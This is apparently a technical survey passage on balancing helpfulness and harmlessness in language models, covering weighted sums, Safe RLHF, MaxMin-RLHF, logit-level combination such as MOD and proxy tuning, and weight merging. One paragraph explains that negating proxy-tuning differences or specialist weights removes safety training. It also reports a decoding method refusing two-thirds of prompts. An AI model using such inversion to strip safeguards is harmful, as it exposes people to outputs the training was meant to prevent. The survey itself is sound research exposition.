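A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves more generally that a mixture of two policies earns the weighted average of their returns, so randomising fills in the dent. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that linear weights can then reach every Pareto-optimal policy, but not if policies must be deterministic. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a weighted sum misses the dented parts of the front. For average scores, that is true only of deterministic policies, and language models normally sample their responses.

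But a user receives one response, not the average. If someone needs a score of at least 0.3 on both objectives, C always provides it and the mixture never does. For the user who asked about hunting, an even chance of a bare list or a refusal is a poor substitute for a list with some legal advice.

The disagreement is about whether to average the scores before or after judging their value. Let f(r) be the value of a response with scores r. The user's average benefit is E[f(r)], while the argument for randomising uses f(E[r]). The two are equal if f is a weighted sum. If f is the lower of the two scores, the mixture is worth 0 by the first formula and 0.5 by the second. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the usual Pareto front is defined on expected returns, which corresponds to averaging first.

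Randomising also makes the weights harder to use. At equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, and a slight change in the weights makes either A or B alone the best. Accordingly, Qiu and colleagues find weighted sums less controllable in some situations. The KL penalty makes this switch more gradual. With β = 0.1 and equal probabilities under the reference model, A and B are equally likely at w = 0.5, and A is 7.4 times as likely as B at w = 0.6.

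### When helpfulness pays for harm

A weighted sum sets a fixed exchange rate between objectives. Suppose a dangerous response scores 10 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, and a safe, useful one scores 3 and 2 respectively. With equal weights, the dangerous response has the higher total, 3 to 2.5. Raising the weight on harmlessness to 0.6 reverses this, but the dangerous response would come out ahead again if its helpfulness were 14. At 0.8, its total is well below the useful response's, but a refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness now ranks above both.

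Bao and colleagues argue that this leaves models alternating between complying with unsafe requests and refusing too often. As evidence, they cite findings that about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, contained exploitable vulnerabilities. That is weak support, since a model can write insecure code simply because it learned from insecure code.

### A limit on harm

A developer can instead set a limit on harm. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that a constraint differs in kind from an objective, because a policy that violates the constraint ranks below every policy that satisfies it, however well the violating policy does otherwise.

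Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harmfulness. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so annotators also label each response as safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the loss pushes the cost below zero for safe responses and above zero for unsafe ones. The policy then has to

maximise E[R(x,y)] subject to E[C(x,y)] + d ≤ 0,

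where d adjusts the strictness of the limit. To solve this, Dai and colleagues introduce a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and look for

min over policies, max over λ, of −E[R(x,y)] + λ·(E[C(x,y)] + d).

When the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for harm. λ can fall when the policy meets the limit. The policy is still trained on a weighted sum, R − λ·C, but the algorithm finds the weight based on a limit the developer chooses.

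After three rounds of this training, human annotators judged 2.45% of a seven-billion-parameter model's responses harmful, down from 53.08%. The constraint doesn't account for all of this drop, because from the second round the researchers also added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, with the KL penalty included, a fixed weight equal to the final λ has the same best policy as Safe RLHF. The advantage therefore probably comes from adjusting λ during training, or from finding a good weight between the ones tested.

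Agnihotri notes that methods using a Lagrange multiplier often satisfy constraints only weakly, or oscillate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the constraint holds, which Safe RLHF lacks.

A more basic difficulty is that the constraint applies to the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but relaxed this because it is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the result "safety compensation". If two responses have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the policy meets the constraint, although the second response is unsafe. Helpfulness no longer offsets harm directly, but very safe answers to some prompts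 offset unsafe answers to others.

Their algorithm, RePO, penalises only the unsafe part of the cost:

maximise E[R(x,y) − λ·max(C(x,y), 0)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A response with a cost of −10 can no longer offset one with a cost of 5. Safe RLHF and RePO started from the same seven-billion-parameter model. Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit, but the cost model still rated 9.4% of its responses unsafe, compared with 3.9% for RePO. RePO was trained against that cost model, so GPT-4's judgement is a useful check. GPT-4 rated 72.0% of RePO's responses safe and 51.2% of Safe RLHF's, which supports the ranking but suggests that both are much less safe than the cost model indicates.

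### The worst case

Max-min aggregation looks only at the lowest score:

maximise min_i E[r_i(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), each r_i belongs to a group of people, and training repeatedly improves the policy for whichever group is currently worst off. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, use the worst case over objectives, while the model is generating. (Researchers also take the minimum over several reward models for one objective, but that guards against errors in the reward models.)

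The lowest score equals the smallest weighted sum that any preference vector can produce, because the least favourable vector puts all its weight on that score. Son and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game between a policy that maximises the weighted sum and weights that minimise it. For any weights, the best policy has a known closed form, and finding the worst weights is a convex problem with only one variable per objective. In the main experiments, the reference model generates 16 continuations of 16 tokens each, and learned value functions predict the final score of each continuation on every objective. The algorithm then computes the worst-case weights and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted sum.

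Because of that last step, the algorithm would still not choose C. If the candidates were A, B and C with equal probabilities, the worst-case weights would be 0.5 and 0.5, and the algorithm would keep A or B. Choosing the candidate with the highest minimum would give C.

The measured benefit is modest. When GPT-4o judged the responses, the lower of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores beat the reference model's in 59.1% of cases, compared with 57.6% for the same decoding method with equal weights. Finding the weights adds less than 4.5% to the generation time, but both versions take about ten times as long as ordinary generation.

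Qiu and colleagues prefer a related rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which still uses the preference vector. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score z, which is max_i w_i·(z_i − r_i). If the ideal is (1, 1), this rule selects C whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625. In the Deep-Sea Treasure experiment, it found several, but not all, of the solutions that the weighted sum had missed.

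### A sum that works like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum and change the scores. For each objective they choose a reference score r_i^ref(x), such as the median score of the starting model's responses to the prompt, and train the policy on

u(x,y) = Σ_i log σ(r_i(x,y) − r_i^ref(x)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r_i − r_i^ref) is the probability that a judge prefers the response on objective i to one with the reference score. If judgements on different objectives are independent given the prompt and response, these probabilities can be multiplied, and u, the sum of their logarithms, is the log-probability that the response is preferred on every objective.

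Their example compares a response that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both objectives to one whose probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99. Each response's raw scores sum to 4.39. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed reward clearly favours the balanced response. Every term of u is negative, so the total can never exceed its worst term, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for a very low harmlessness score.

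Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small policy to be helpful and harmless, and compared the transformation with the best of nine weighted sums. They counted a response as a win only if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformation won more often, even for policies close to the starting model, where over-optimisation is unlikely to explain the gain. However, this test measures exactly what the transformation is designed to improve. Users of the transformation must also still choose how to balance the objectives, because lowering the reference score for one shifts training towards the other.

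Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use a similar idea from economics, a transformation that is sensitive to low scores and insensitive to high ones. They also report that it makes models more helpful and less harmful than averaging does. Improving every reward at once is still hard. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, count how often an image generator beats its baseline on every reward. With their own method, it did so for 48.0% of samples with two rewards and only 17.1% with four.

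### The rules side by side

The table applies each rule to single responses and leaves out the KL penalty. The log-sigmoid rows use reference scores of 0 and show the probability that a response is good on both objectives.

| Rule | A (1, 0) | B (0, 1) | C (0.4, 0.4) | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A or B |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 on helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |
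| Most helpful with harmlessness of at least 0.3 | excluded | 0 | 0.40 | C |
| Highest minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | C |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.358 | A or B |
| Log-sigmoid, all scores doubled | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.476 | C |

The log-sigmoid rule depends on the scale of the scores, because the curve is nearly straight over a short range. Bradley-Terry scores have a fixed scale, since a difference of 1 always means the same odds of being preferred. Ratings between 0 and 1 would need rescaling first.

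The choices change when a rule applies to the policy's averages, as in Safe RLHF and MaxMin-RLHF. The best policy with an average harmlessness of at least 0.3 gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, so most of its responses fall below the limit. The policy that maximizes the lowest average gives A and B equally often. RePO applies its penalty to each response, and with a limit of 0.3 it selects C once λ exceeds 2.

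### The case for the weighted sum

A weighted sum is simple, and a preference vector is easy to state and to change. Its closed-form best policy also splits into a separate factor for each objective:

π_ref(y|x)·exp(r₁(x,y)/β)^w₁ · … · exp(r_k(x,y)/β)^w_k, up to a constant.

This is what makes it possible to train models separately and combine them later. A minimum of averages doesn't split up in this way.

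Weights may be hard to choose even when they are easy to state. Roijers and colleagues argue that setting them in advance requires people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, and that people find it easier to pick from actual alternatives. A developer could show users the responses from several policies and let them choose.

The alternatives also still rely on sums. Safe RLHF and robust decoding both use a weighted sum at every step, but the algorithm sets the weights. The log-sigmoid rule is a plain sum of transformed scores and keeps the closed form, with u in place of r. For a developer worried that a high score on one objective will offset a low score on another, transforming the scores is probably the easiest option to try. If certain responses are unacceptable whatever their other merits, a penalty on each unsafe response matches the goal better than a limit on average harm.

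### Who sets the weights when people disagree?

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons already weights people by how much of the data they supply. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer A to B and the rest always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model predicts A with probability 0.8, so A's reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. A weaker KL penalty then makes the policy favor the majority's choice more strongly. If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, the optimal policy chooses A 80% of the time when the penalty's weight β is 1, 94% when β is 0.5 and practically always when β is 0.1.

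Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with accuracies of 66.8% and 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large, the model's accuracy was 71.6% for that group and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

They also prove what they call an impossibility result. For a group with sufficiently distinctive preferences, a policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of that group's own best policy by at least an amount that grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. Any single policy must fall short for at least one group when groups want different things, so max-min training can't remove the shortfall. It only changes who bears it, following the egalitarian rule from social choice theory (the study of combining individual preferences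 into a collective decision) that society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off member.

In an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, the max-min policy helped the minority. GPT-4 preferred it to the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. With a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one data, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. Balancing the data raised them to 56.0% and 52.0%, so part of the problem was how annotators were sampled. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

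Applying max-min also requires knowing which group is worst off, and comparisons alone can't establish this. Subtracting 10 from all of one group's scores changes none of the predicted choices, but it could make that group the worst off under every policy. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as equally well off before max-min can be applied. Subtracting 10 wouldn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses, although stretching one group's scores would still give that group more influence.

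Giving each user their own preference vector avoids this decision for matters of taste, such as humour or length. It doesn't settle how a model should answer a request that could harm other people, since those people have no say in the user's weights.

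## How are separate models combined at the logits?

Under fairly strict assumptions, adding up the specialists' weighted logits gives exactly the policy that training on the weighted reward would have produced.

### From the closed-form solution to a product

Suppose each specialist is the best policy for its own reward, and all of them have the same reference model and the same KL penalty β. Then

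π_i(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r_i(x,y)/β) / Z_i(x).

Rearranging gives exp(r_i/β) = Z_i·π_i/π_ref. The specialist's probabilities therefore determine its reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The best policy for the weighted reward is proportional to π_ref·exp(r₁/β)^w₁ · … · exp(r_k/β)^w_k. Substituting, and dropping the constants Z_i, we get

π_w(y|x) ∝ π_ref·(π₁/π_ref)^w₁ · … · (π_k/π_ref)^w_k = π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_k(y|x)^w_k.

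To find the best policy for any preference vector, we multiply the specialists' probabilities, each raised to its weight, and rescale the products to sum to one. The reference model cancels out because the weights sum to one. This step requires no reward model.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of log-probabilities. A token's log-probability under a model is its logit minus a number shared by all candidate tokens. The rescaling cancels that number, so adding weighted logits gives the same result.

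The weights work as intended only if all the specialists were trained with the same β. If the helpfulness specialist was trained with β = 0.1 and the harmlessness specialist with β = 0.2, equal weights give helpfulness twice the intended influence relative to harmlessness, because the product weights each objective by w_i/β_i. A specialist trained with a weaker penalty moves further from the reference model, so it has more effect on the combined logits.

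Without any penalty, the method fails altogether. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses. Response A scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and B scores the reverse. Of C and D, one scores 0.5 on both objectives and the other scores 0 on both. At equal weights, the one scoring 0.5 is best, but the helpfulness specialist always writes A and the harmlessness specialist always writes B, so their probabilities don't show whether C or D is better. With a KL penalty, both specialists give more probability to the better of C and D. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which covers any penalty that lets a specialist's probabilities fall to exactly zero and any method that uses only the specialists and the reference model.

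### One token step

Suppose three tokens could come next, and two specialists have equal weights. The product takes the square root of each probability, multiplies and rescales.

| Token | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Product | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.325 |

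Before rescaling, the product is √(0.60·0.05) = 0.173 for the first token and 0.35 for the second. The three products sum to 0.696, and dividing each by this sum gives the values in the table.

Neither specialist ranks the second token first, but both give it a moderate probability, and the product makes it twice as likely as either alternative. Averaging the probabilities leaves the three tokens nearly level. If the model always picks the most probable token, the product selects the second one whenever the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.22 and 0.78, while averaging selects it only between about 0.45 and 0.55.

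Averaging the models' probabilities for complete responses is the same as picking one model at random and letting it answer. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use this to show that an average can't be more accurate than the best model in it. If one model solves 60% of problems and the other 40%, an equal average solves 50%. A product of the probabilities can be more accurate than the best model, because it moves probability towards answers on which the models agree.

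They tested pairs of models, and pairs of prompts for one model, on tasks such as arithmetic and database queries. Most combinations that favour agreement outperformed the better component alone, though not on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Taking the minimum of the two probabilities, which favours agreement even more than taking their product, worked best overall. These tasks have correct answers, so the results aren't direct evidence about trade-offs between preferences.

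### Multi-Objective Decoding

Shi and colleagues turned the product rule into an algorithm, Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD). At each step, every specialist computes a log-probability for each token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far. MOD multiplies each specialist's log-probabilities by that specialist's preference weight, adds the results for each token, and appends the token with the highest total. New preference weights change only the multiplication, so users can adjust the balance for each request.

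Picking the highest total is an attempt to find the most probable response under π_w, rather than a random sample from it. Shi and colleagues show that, among all responses with at least as much weighted reward, this one has the highest probability under the reference model. If another response had at least as much reward and a higher probability under the reference model, it would also be more probable under π_w.

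The specialists must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Otherwise the same position in two vocabularies could stand for different pieces of text, and adding the scores would be meaningless. They may differ in size and architecture, which ordinary weight merging doesn't allow. (Shi and colleagues also prove that weight merging can miss the best policy even when every specialist is optimal.)

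Combining the models by a product follows from the usual KL penalty, and other penalties lead to other rules. If the trained and reference models are swapped in the KL divergence, MOD uses a weighted harmonic mean, which omits a normalising term from the exact solution. In the example above, this gives the second token a probability of 0.65. The penalty used to train the specialists therefore affects how strongly the combination favours compromise.

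Real specialists are never quite optimal, so Shi and colleagues also bound the effect of their errors. Let L be the largest difference, over all responses, between a specialist's log-probability and that of the ideal specialist. Let C be an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to each specialist, whether real or ideal. They prove that the KL divergence between the combined policy and the best one is at most

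2·e^C·L.

The factor e^C is unnecessary. For any response, the weighted sum of log-probabilities and the logarithm of the rescaling constant are each wrong by at most L, so the divergence can't exceed 2L.

Even 2L may be large, because L covers a complete response. An error of 0.01 per token can add up to 2 over 200 tokens, which allows a divergence of 4. The bound applies to the exact product over complete responses, which MOD only approximates.

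### Complete responses and next tokens

The exact rule multiplies the models' probabilities for each complete response and rescales once. Rescaling again requires a sum over every possible response, so decoding methods instead apply the rule to one token at a time and rescale at each step. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) calls the exact rule a global product of experts and the token-by-token version a local product of experts.

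The difference between them has a simple form. Let z_t be the sum of the products over all candidate tokens at step t, before rescaling. In the table above it is 0.696. If q(y|x) is the probability of a response under token-by-token sampling, the exact policy is

π_w(y|x) ∝ q(y|x)·z₁·z₂ · … · z_T,

where T is the length of the response. Each z_t equals 1 when the specialists agree completely about the next token, and approaches 0 as their predictions diverge. The exact rule penalises responses that lead to a point where the specialists disagree. Token-by-token sampling leaves this penalty out.

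Suppose both specialists start an answer with "Yes" or "It", each with probability 0.5. After "Yes", the helpfulness specialist continues with a plain list 99% of the time and a warning 1% of the time, and the harmlessness specialist does the reverse. After "It", both specialists have the same probabilities as each other for every continuation. Token-by-token sampling gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 because it ignores how the specialists differ on later tokens. The exact rule takes that difference into account and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.17.

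Chan and colleagues show the problem in GPT-2, a small and old model. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suit both. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to empty phrases such as "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. The exact product gave relatively more to "Carl Sagan", who was both a physicist and an author.

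They then scored 200 completions using a prompt that asks for a favourite physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the exact product's scores, but only 0.090 with the token-by-token scores. All 200 completions came from a search that used the token-by-token rule, so the comparison covers how the two rules rank the same candidates.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may make MOD's results worse. Their general algorithm can keep several partial responses and compare their products without rescaling, which accounts for the models' disagreement so far. In their main experiments, however, they kept only one partial response.

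Chan and colleagues use a more thorough remedy, sequential Monte Carlo. The algorithm writes several responses in parallel. When it samples tokens from the local product, it multiplies each response's importance by z_t at every step, which restores the missing factors. Occasionally it drops responses with low importance and copies those with high importance. As the number of parallel responses grows, the results approach the exact product. In their tests, better approximations of products and minimums mostly came with higher accuracy. But writing ten responses at once takes far more computation than MOD.

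Chan and colleagues also do without a shared tokenizer by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, since all text can be represented as bytes.

### Combining three TÜLU models

One test of MOD combines three models from the TÜLU 2 family. The coding model has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on examples of code. The safety and general models have 13 billion parameters each and were trained with DPO on comparisons, which came from data on helpfulness and harmlessness for the safety model and from UltraFeedback's general quality ratings for the general model. The table lists the weights for the coding, safety and general models, in that order. Codex@1 is the percentage of programming problems solved at the first attempt.

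| Model or weights | Codex@1 | Toxic responses (%) | Mathematics (GSM) | Reasoning (BBH) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding model | 41.68 | 5 | 33 | 49.1 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 0 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| General model | 27.4 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 21.95 | 0.01 | 48.5 | 55.74 |
| (0.57, 0.1, 0.33) | 35.37 | 0.63 | 49 | 55 |
| (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.12 | 0.58 | 44 | 52.96 |

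With three quarters of the weight on the coding model, the combination beats that model in every column, including coding. All three combinations also score higher on reasoning than any component model. Averaging the models' probabilities for complete responses couldn't raise a score above that of the best component.

Near-equal weights give the best reasoning score and almost no toxic responses, but the coding score falls to 21.95, below even the safety model's. Shi and colleagues don't investigate why. A plausible explanation is that a problem has many correct programs, and a program that starts in one model's style and continues in another's may not run. Mixing two polite sentences usually still produces a valid sentence.

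The formal guarantee doesn't cover this experiment, because the models have different sizes and starting points, and one of them was never trained on preferences. Shi and colleagues extend the theory to such a model by assuming that fine-tuning on examples implicitly maximises some reward. They tried only three sets of mixing weights, without tuning them. A developer who wants to combine models like these should probably test many more, since a combination with seemingly balanced weights may lack a skill that every component model has.

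### GenARM: reward models that guide a frozen policy

MOD requires a complete specialist model for every objective, which can be too expensive to train when the policy has 70 billion parameters. GenARM (Xu and colleagues) instead keeps the large model frozen and trains a smaller autoregressive reward model for each objective.

Since its reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, such a model fits directly into the closed-form solution. With k objectives, the probability of the next token is proportional to

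π_base(y_t)·π_r1(y_t)^(w₁/β) · … · π_rk(y_t)^(w_k/β),

where π_base is the frozen model and every probability depends on the prompt and the response so far. Unlike the reference model in MOD, the frozen model stays in the formula. It supplies the fluency and knowledge, and the reward models shift its choices.

Suppose the frozen model gives three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The reward model for helpfulness gives them (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the one for harmlessness gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). With equal weights and β = 1, the combined probabilities are about (0.45, 0.38, 0.16), so the first token remains the most likely. With β = 0.5, the reward models have more influence, and the second token becomes the most likely, with combined probabilities of about (0.39, 0.47, 0.13).

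Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a user who asks how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness suggests using the president's profile photo, while one trained only for harmlessness refuses and gives no useful information. With equal coefficients, GenARM warns about impersonation and suggests a parody account.

Training the reward model does not involve the frozen model. This is the main difference from DPO, which ties the reward to a particular reference model. A developer can therefore train a small reward model once and pair it with several larger models that share its vocabulary.

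In one test, a seven-billion-parameter reward model guided TÜLU 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the largest model, guidance achieved more than 70% of the improvement in win rate that DPO training did against the smallest TÜLU model. Against GPT-4, it achieved over 60% of the improvement if the win rate was adjusted for length, and about 50% if not. Xu and colleagues also used two seven-billion-parameter reward models to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in a 65-billion-parameter model. They lacked the resources to train that model for comparison.

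In theory, an autoregressive reward model can represent any reward. This theorem guarantees the right policy only if the product is applied to complete responses, but GenARM, like MOD, samples from the product at each token.

The coefficients also need calibration. In the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, Xu and colleagues varied the helpfulness coefficient from 0 to 1 and the harmlessness coefficient from 5 to 0. Harmlessness evidently needed a much larger coefficient to cover the range of trade-offs, so a user's preference vector couldn't be used directly as the coefficients.

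In theory, training GenARM's reward models separately is harmless, because the weighted rewards add up correctly if each model is right and the scales match. Any conflict that Lin et al. attribute to separate training must therefore come from errors in the reward models, mismatched scales or the token-by-token approximation. Joint training may help with the first two. Lin et al. and Xie et al. both replace the separate reward models with a single one that takes the preference vector as an input.

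### Proxy tuning

Small models can also guide a large one without any dedicated reward model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use two versions of a small model, one before and one after fine-tuning. The difference between their logits shows what fine-tuning changed, and proxy tuning adds this difference to the logits of a large model that has had no such training:

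large model + (small tuned model − small untuned model).

In terms of probabilities, proxy tuning computes π_large·π_tuned/π_untuned. Shi and colleagues point out that this follows from the same closed-form solution. If the small model was tuned for a reward r, the ratio π_tuned/π_untuned is proportional to exp(r/β), the factor needed to tune the large model for r. The two small models together act as a reward model that scores every token. GenARM learns a single distribution to score tokens, so it runs one small model per objective. Proxy tuning needs two for the first objective, but developers can often download both.

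Shi and colleagues also give a version for several objectives:

π_large·(π_tuned,1/π_untuned)^w₁ · … · (π_tuned,k/π_untuned)^w_k.

All the ratios share one untuned model, so k objectives require k + 1 small models.

Liu and colleagues used proxy tuning to guide the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its seven-billion-parameter versions. On average over five measures, this closed 88% of the gap between the large untuned model and Meta's tuned version of it, but the share varied widely between measures.

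| Measure (70-billion-parameter model) | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic problems (accuracy) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic responses (%) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| True and informative answers (%) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Proxy tuning closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic, but it did better than direct tuning on truthfulness. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights unchanged may preserve more of its knowledge. They also found that proxy tuning most influenced tokens related to reasoning and style.

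Results on code were weaker. Guided by a seven-billion-parameter coding model, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7% of the problems in one test and 50.6% in another. The small coding model alone solved 68.9% and 53.6%, so the large model added little or nothing. A large model trained directly on code solved 89.2% and 67.6%. A small guide seems to work well for passing on ways of responding, such as following instructions and avoiding toxic text, but much less well when the skill itself has to come from the extra training.

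Proxy tuning needs the large model's token probabilities but not its weights, so a company could in principle let customers adapt its model without releasing it. Liu and colleagues used it to improve GPT-3.5's answers about recent events, although the interface gave only the five highest log-probabilities at each step. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) also removes the shared-vocabulary requirement for proxy tuning. It used byte probabilities from tuned and untuned versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to adjust those of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama model alone and the small tuned model.

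The same arithmetic can remove safety training. Swapping the two small models makes the difference push the large model towards whatever training had discouraged, and researchers have used this to get around safeguards. Shi and colleagues report a similar effect with MOD. When they gave a helpfulness specialist a weight of 5 and a harmlessness specialist a weight of −4, the average harmlessness score fell to −14.88, from −8.26 with helpfulness alone. A developer who publishes a model trained to be harmless, with its token probabilities, therefore also gives others a way to make other models harmful.

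### When the specialists' scores have different scales

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) is meant to correct mismatched scales automatically. At each step, a small model generates seven short continuations. Three add-ons to a larger model, trained with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness respectively, then score each continuation. The score is the DPO reward averaged over the tokens, which measures how much more probable the add-on makes the continuation than the larger model alone does.

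The typical standard deviation of the scores across the seven continuations was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty, so with equal weights honesty would have less than a tenth of the influence. Swiss-Knife therefore standardises each score across the continuations before weighting it, as GDPO does during training, and it shares GDPO's weakness when scores barely differ.

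Without standardisation, the overall score from a language-model judge fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Quality and honesty fell sharply while safety hardly changed, as expected from the spreads. But this test also removed the standardisation that balances the rewards against another part of the selection rule, so the mismatch between objectives may explain only some of the drop.

Equalising the influence didn't give users much control either. Across seven preference vectors, the correlation between the weight on an objective and the score on it was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

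Karmakar and colleagues also ran MOD, which refused 66.6% of the prompts. It scored badly even with all the weight on helpfulness, where MOD is equivalent to using the helpfulness specialist alone. The poor scores were therefore probably due at least in part to the specialists, and combining their logits could not be expected to fix that.

Another option is to combine specialists inside the network. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) adds up the specialists' contributions to the internal state at every layer, in proportions that a small gating network sets from the text being processed. The paper cites an earlier study by Kong and others in which this worked better than combining parameters or logits. The proportions can differ between a risky prompt and a harmless one, while MOD applies the same weights to both. If the goal is a weighted sum of rewards, fixed weights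 would be right for every prompt given optimal specialists and exact decoding, so prompt-dependent proportions are useful mainly because real specialists and decoding are imperfect.

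## How are separate policies merged in weight space, and when does it fail?

Combining logits requires running every specialist at every token, whereas a merged model is a single network, so generation costs the same however many objectives there are. If θ_i stands for all the parameters of specialist i, the merged model has the parameters

θ = λ₁·θ₁ + … + λ_k·θ_k,

where the merging coefficients λ_i sum to one. The simplest choice is to set them equal to the user's preference vector w.

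A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging parameters need not average behaviour, and it is surprising that merging works. The product rule for logits follows from the KL-penalised objective, but merging has no comparable derivation, and the case for it is mostly experimental.

### Rewarded Soups

In "rewarded soups", Rame and colleagues start from one model that has already learned to follow instructions, train a separate copy on each reward, and average the copies' parameters. The coefficients of the average can be the weights the user gives each reward, or developers can try several sets on held-out prompts and keep the best, without further training. The name comes from "model soups", an earlier technique that averages copies trained for the same objective with different settings.

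The language experiments used a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model and PPO. Training changed only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen network. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. The merged models' scores formed a curve above the straight line between the two specialists' scores. This curve passed through the result of training directly on the average of the two rewards.

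Rame and colleagues also trained a series of policies on different weightings and compared their front with the one from merging, using a version of hypervolume where lower is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and the series 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging was slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Merging the policies from two training runs therefore gave nearly the same front as training many. Rame and colleagues suggest that merging sometimes does better because averaging also reduces the random variation between training runs.

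These were fairly easy tests, because the rewards didn't conflict much. For the assistant and question-answering tasks, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that merging is likely to do worse when rewards are fully opposed. In image captioning, merging did worse than direct training when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a metric that worsened the other scores when used for training. Results for an image generator also got worse when they added a reward inversely correlated with image quality.

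In another experiment, three copies of a model that locates objects in images were trained to specialise in small, medium and large objects respectively. Averaging their weights equally cancelled out the specialisation, returning performance to roughly that of the starting model. Training on all three rewards at once did no better, so the difficulty came from the objectives as well as the merging.

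Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) apply the same method to personal taste in *Personalized Soups*. They use three pairs of opposed preferences: simple or expert language, brief or detailed answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. They train one policy for each of the six options and average the weights of the three that a user picks, so six training runs cover eight combinations.

### Linear mode connectivity

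Rewarded Soups relies on a property called linear mode connectivity. Let R_j(θ) be the average reward on objective j of a model with parameters θ. The property holds if, for every objective and all non-negative coefficients that sum to one,

R_j(λ₁·θ₁ + … + λ_k·θ_k) ≥ λ₁·R_j(θ₁) + … + λ_k·R_j(θ_k).

Suppose one specialist averages 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other averages 1 and 2. An equal merge satisfies the condition if it averages at least 2 for helpfulness and at least 1 for harmlessness.

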